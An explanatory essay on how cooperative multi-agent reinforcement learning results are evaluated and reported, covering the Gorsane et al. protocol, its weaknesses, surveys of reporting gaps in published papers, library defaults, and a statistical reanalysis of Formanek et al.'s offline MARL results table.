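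Two million steps is a budget, and learning may not have finished by then. Gorsane and colleagues chose it partly because StarCraft is one of the most computationally demanding environments, and they want readers to interpret every result in light of the computing time used. They also ask researchers to tune all competing algorithms with the same budget.

The protocol leaves the choice of tasks to the designers of each environment, who should name a compulsory set. Gorsane and colleagues show why using the original StarCraft data of Samvelyan and colleagues, which cover four algorithms on 14 maps with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX was the best algorithm. On a subset of six maps, two from each level of difficulty, QMIX and VDN were indistinguishable and VDN learned faster. Papers typically use about six maps, so a researcher who picks maps after seeing the results can change which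 algorithm comes out best.

### Weaknesses of the protocol

For comparing algorithms, 320 final test episodes per run are enough, because differences between runs usually cause more uncertainty. With ten runs, sampling error gives the mean win rate a margin of error of at most 1.7 points, while a standard deviation of 10 points between the runs' true win rates gives a margin of about 7 points.

The use of only 32 episodes per test during training is a bigger weakness, because these tests are used to choose the checkpoint for the final test, and with so few episodes the chosen checkpoint is often worse than the best one available. The final score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen team, so readers can't detect this loss from the results.

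The defaults also give on-policy algorithms more checkpoints to choose from. An on-policy run of 20 million steps, tested every 10,000 steps, has 2,000 checkpoints, while an off-policy run has 200. When learning is unstable, the extra checkpoints raise the absolute metric. Testing on-policy algorithms every 100,000 steps removes this advantage. The protocol's official software, InstaDeep's *MARL-eval*, in effect requires this adjustment, because it accepts data only if every algorithm has the same number of evaluations.

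Gorsane and colleagues give ambiguous instructions for confidence intervals. They ask for intervals "computed over independent evaluation runs", their term for test episodes, but in their worked example they compute the intervals over training runs. Only intervals over training runs are valid for comparing algorithms.

Gorsane and colleagues almost certainly intend the best policy to be chosen separately for each run, but their main text is unclear. It refers to the best "average (over training runs)" joint policy, which sounds like the maximum-return rule of Papoudakis and colleagues. However, the summary box has a separate final score for each run, and in the worked example they save and re-test the best checkpoint of each run. InstaDeep also stores final scores run by run.

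A paper should still state its rule, because the two rules give very different results when runs peak at different times. In the worked example, Gorsane and colleagues also seem to choose a checkpoint separately for each measure, so two columns of one table can describe different teams.

Choosing the best checkpoint of each run hides instability. Gorsane and colleagues suggest that readers judge robustness from the learning curves, but averaging over ten runs smooths out collapses that happen at different times. Suppose each run wins no games at a random fifth of its evaluations and 90% of its games at the rest. A single run's curve then has a standard deviation of 36 points, while the average curve stays around 72% with a standard deviation of 11 points.

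The gap between the final evaluation, at 90%, and the end of the average curve, at 72%, is a better warning sign. It must come from instability or a difference in test conditions, because the final evaluation uses new episodes, which rules out selection bias.

#### Normalised scores depend on the competitors

The protocol gives the worst algorithm on each task a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, so an algorithm's score depends on which others the researcher included. In this invented example, adding a weak algorithm D reverses the order of A and B.

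| Algorithm | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Average normalised score without D | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 14 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 15 | 0 | – | 0.25 |

D's very low return on task 2 widens the scale there, which makes A's poor result look acceptable even though the returns of A, B and C did not change.

In their worked example, Gorsane and colleagues trained IQL, VDN and QMIX ten times each on Flatland, a simulated railway where five trains have to reach their destinations. They describe normalising the final returns within each set of three runs, one per algorithm. If they did this, the best algorithm in each set gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however small the difference between them. Three identical algorithms would then each have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.44 between runs. The published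 intervals imply standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.49, so most of their width may come from the normalisation. Gorsane and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about the three algorithms because the intervals overlapped.

Normalised scores also hide cases where every algorithm performs poorly. QMIX averaged 0.56 on Flatland, but only 16% of its trains arrived. Normalising against fixed reference points, such as the return of a random policy and a published reference score, would solve both problems. Papers should also print the raw returns.

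### What published papers leave out

Gorsane and colleagues recorded the evaluation details of 75 papers on cooperative learning, published from 2016 to 2022.

| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Training length | 65 of 75 |
| How they averaged over runs | 54 |
| Number of training runs | 53 |
| Any measure of spread | 49 |
| Test episodes per evaluation | 26 |
| Interval between evaluations | 20 |
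| A statistical test | 1 |

Only two papers used the absolute metric. The protocol's defaults for in-training evaluation also have little support. Four papers reported using 32 episodes and four reported evaluating every 10,000 steps. These were the most common choices among papers that stated their settings, but most papers did not state them.

The survey also shows that published scores for the same algorithm differ widely. Twelve papers reported a win rate for QMIX on the StarCraft map MMM2, ranging from roughly 40% to 90%. Differences in game version and training length, which ranged from 2 to 60 million steps, explained part of this variation. But papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they reported, still reported different win rates. Gorsane and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to unreported details of the code or the evaluation. Luck probably contributed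 too, because most papers use few training runs.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. Of the new papers, 31% reported no measure of spread, compared with 33.8% in the earlier survey. The share that stated the number of test episodes fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. With 29 papers, changes of this size could easily be chance, so there is no clear trend in either direction. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely, except on easy maps that newer algorithms solve almost perfectly.

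Papers on offline learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games, had similar reporting gaps. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, examined five prominent papers. Two did not state how often they tested, one did not give the number of seeds, and no StarCraft map appeared in all five. All five compared their method with a baseline called multi-agent CQL or something similar, but these baselines were quite different algorithms.

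Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines on the same recorded data, with ten seeds each, and compared them with the published scores. Their baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. This is good evidence that the field had overstated its progress, although the count somewhat favors the baselines, because they used the better of their baselines on each dataset and "matched" seems to include cases where a statistical test found no significant difference.

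The best-checkpoint rule is a particular problem in offline learning because finding the best checkpoint requires testing in the environment, and offline learning assumes that such tests are unavailable or limited. After 25,000 training steps on one StarCraft map, a version of QMIX scored higher than an algorithm that imitates the recorded play, but after 50,000 it scored lower. A researcher would need those tests to know when to stop QMIX. Formanek and colleagues therefore use the score at the end of a fixed training budget as the main result, and also report the maximum and the average over training.

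### What the software does by default

Some libraries now automate part of the reporting. *BenchMARL* (2023) introduced a library for comparing algorithms and adopted the same reporting format as InstaDeep's *Mava*, a collection of algorithm implementations. Both can write their results to files that the MARL-eval software reads, and BenchMARL does this by default, according to its *Reporting and plotting*.

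The format can hold the return of every test episode, for every evaluation of every run, followed by a final evaluation with ten times as many episodes. With these data, a reader can apply any of the scoring rules, subtract sampling error from the learning curve and redo the comparison with one score per run. But the format also allows a win rate to be recorded as a single number, without the number of games used to calculate it. It has no field for the checkpoint used in the final evaluation or for how the agents chose their actions.

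*EPyMARL*, the library that Papoudakis and colleagues released with their benchmark, doesn't save trained models by default, so a researcher who keeps this setting can't re-test the best checkpoint later. *EPyMARL 2.0* logs the mean and standard deviation of the test returns, but a reader can't detect rare failures from these. Its plotting script shades one standard deviation across runs. The script can also smooth the curves, which hides instability, and show only each algorithm's best settings, which adds the selection bias of tuning. Users can also choose whether to sum or average the agents' individual rewards, which changes a five-agent team's return by a factor of five.

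Ray, a general-purpose library, restarts all test environments before each evaluation by default, so that no score includes an episode that began under older network weights. Its documentation warns users who switch off random action choices that the best policy a policy-gradient algorithm finds may be stochastic. BenchMARL lets users set the evaluation interval, the number of episodes, whether actions are deterministic and whether checkpoints are saved, so naming the library in a paper doesn't tell readers how the evaluation worked.

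Faster simulators have weakened the main excuse for using few runs. *JaxMARL* (2023) does many training runs in parallel and includes an approximate version of the StarCraft benchmark that works without the game. InstaDeep tested Mava's algorithms on 45 scenarios with ten seeds each, after 40 tuning trials per algorithm.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in which score they report. For example, *Two-Bridge* reports the score of the last checkpoint, while Wang and colleagues report the highest point of an average curve.

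### What a paper should state

Readers can check a reported team reward if the paper gives the following details:

- the number of training steps and runs, the seeds, and any runs left out;
- the interval between in-training evaluations and the number of episodes in each;
- the checkpoint rule, precise enough to distinguish the best checkpoint of each run from the best point on the average curve;
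- the number of episodes in the final evaluation, and whether they are new or also helped to choose the checkpoint or the settings;
- how the agents chose their actions in each test, with the time limit, the scenarios and the version of the environment;
- whether the ± sign means a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it covers runs or episodes;
- the raw returns, and the reference points for any normalised score;
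- the number of settings tried for each algorithm, and whether the published scores come from new runs;
- a link to the return of every test episode, and to the saved checkpoints.

A paper can report most of this in a few sentences, such as: "We trained each algorithm ten times for 2 million steps and played 32 test games every 10,000 steps. We re-tested the best checkpoint of each run on 320 new games, with exploration off. We report the mean of the ten run scores with a 95% interval over runs, next to the mean of each run's last ten evaluations."

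### Reading a table that omits some of it

When a paper leaves out a detail, a reader can assume the least favourable common practice and see which conclusions survive.

1. If there is no checkpoint rule, assume that the score is the peak of a learning curve, which short tests can inflate by about 20 points.
2. If there is no episode count, assume 32. The margin from sampling error alone is then up to 17 points for one run and 8 points for an average of five.
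3. If there are five runs or fewer, or no number, treat gaps of less than about 15 points in win rate as unresolved. This assumes that runs have a standard deviation of 10 points.
4. If the ± sign has no definition, take it as a standard error, which allows for the most uncertainty.
5. Look up the baselines' scores in other papers. A baseline that does much worse than usual may have had poor settings.
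6. Check that the numbers are consistent with one another.

The main results table of Formanek and colleagues is a good test because it gives three scores for every algorithm. The rows below cover two algorithms on two simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. Both algorithms learned from recordings of mostly good play. IDDPG+BC trains the agents independently and keeps them close to the recorded behaviour, while MADDPG+CQL uses a central critic with conservative value estimates. Each entry is a mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

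| Task | Score | IDDPG+BC | MADDPG+CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, four agents | Final | 267 ± 75 | 103 ± 604 |
| | Maximum | 978 ± 3 | 1,191 ± 642 |
| | Average over training | 401 ± 283 | 541 ± 628 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | Final | 5,412 ± 501 | 3,876 ± 996 |
| | Maximum | 5,734 ± 291 | 2,988 ± 1,659 |
| | Average over training | 4,765 ± 1,434 | 1,736 ± 1,812 |

Formanek and colleagues state the number of runs, the meaning of the ± sign and the length of the final test (32 episodes). The table doesn't show how often they tested during training or how they computed the maximum. They cite Papoudakis and colleagues for the maximum, so it is probably the highest point of the average curve, without a re-test.

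On Ant, the winner depends on the rule. IDDPG+BC has the higher final score, but MADDPG+CQL has the higher maximum and average. Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the standard errors, and none of the three gaps is much larger than its standard error. The final scores, for example, differ by 163 with a standard error of 193. So the experiment didn't separate the two algorithms on this task. On HalfCheetah, IDDPG+BC leads under all three rules, and its lead in the final score is 4.4 standard errors.

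MADDPG+CQL fails the consistency check on HalfCheetah, where its maximum of 2,988 is well below its final score of 3,876. A curve's maximum can't be lower than its last point, so the two scores probably come from different runs or different tests.

The significance marks are also inconsistent with ten runs per algorithm. Formanek and colleagues compare the final scores of two algorithms in 18 pairs and mark seven of the differences as not significant. But if each algorithm had ten runs, Welch's t-test on the printed means and standard deviations gives a significant difference for four of those seven. On one StarCraft dataset, for example, the scores are 5.35 ± 0.44 and 4.85 ± 0.12, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. With five runs per algorithm, all 18 marks agree with the printed numbers.

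The test may therefore have used five runs, or the marks may come from an earlier version of the data. Formanek and colleagues have published their raw results, so readers can check. Their HalfCheetah ranking doesn't depend on which is true, because the gap in the final score is still 3.1 standard errors with five runs (p-value about 0.02).
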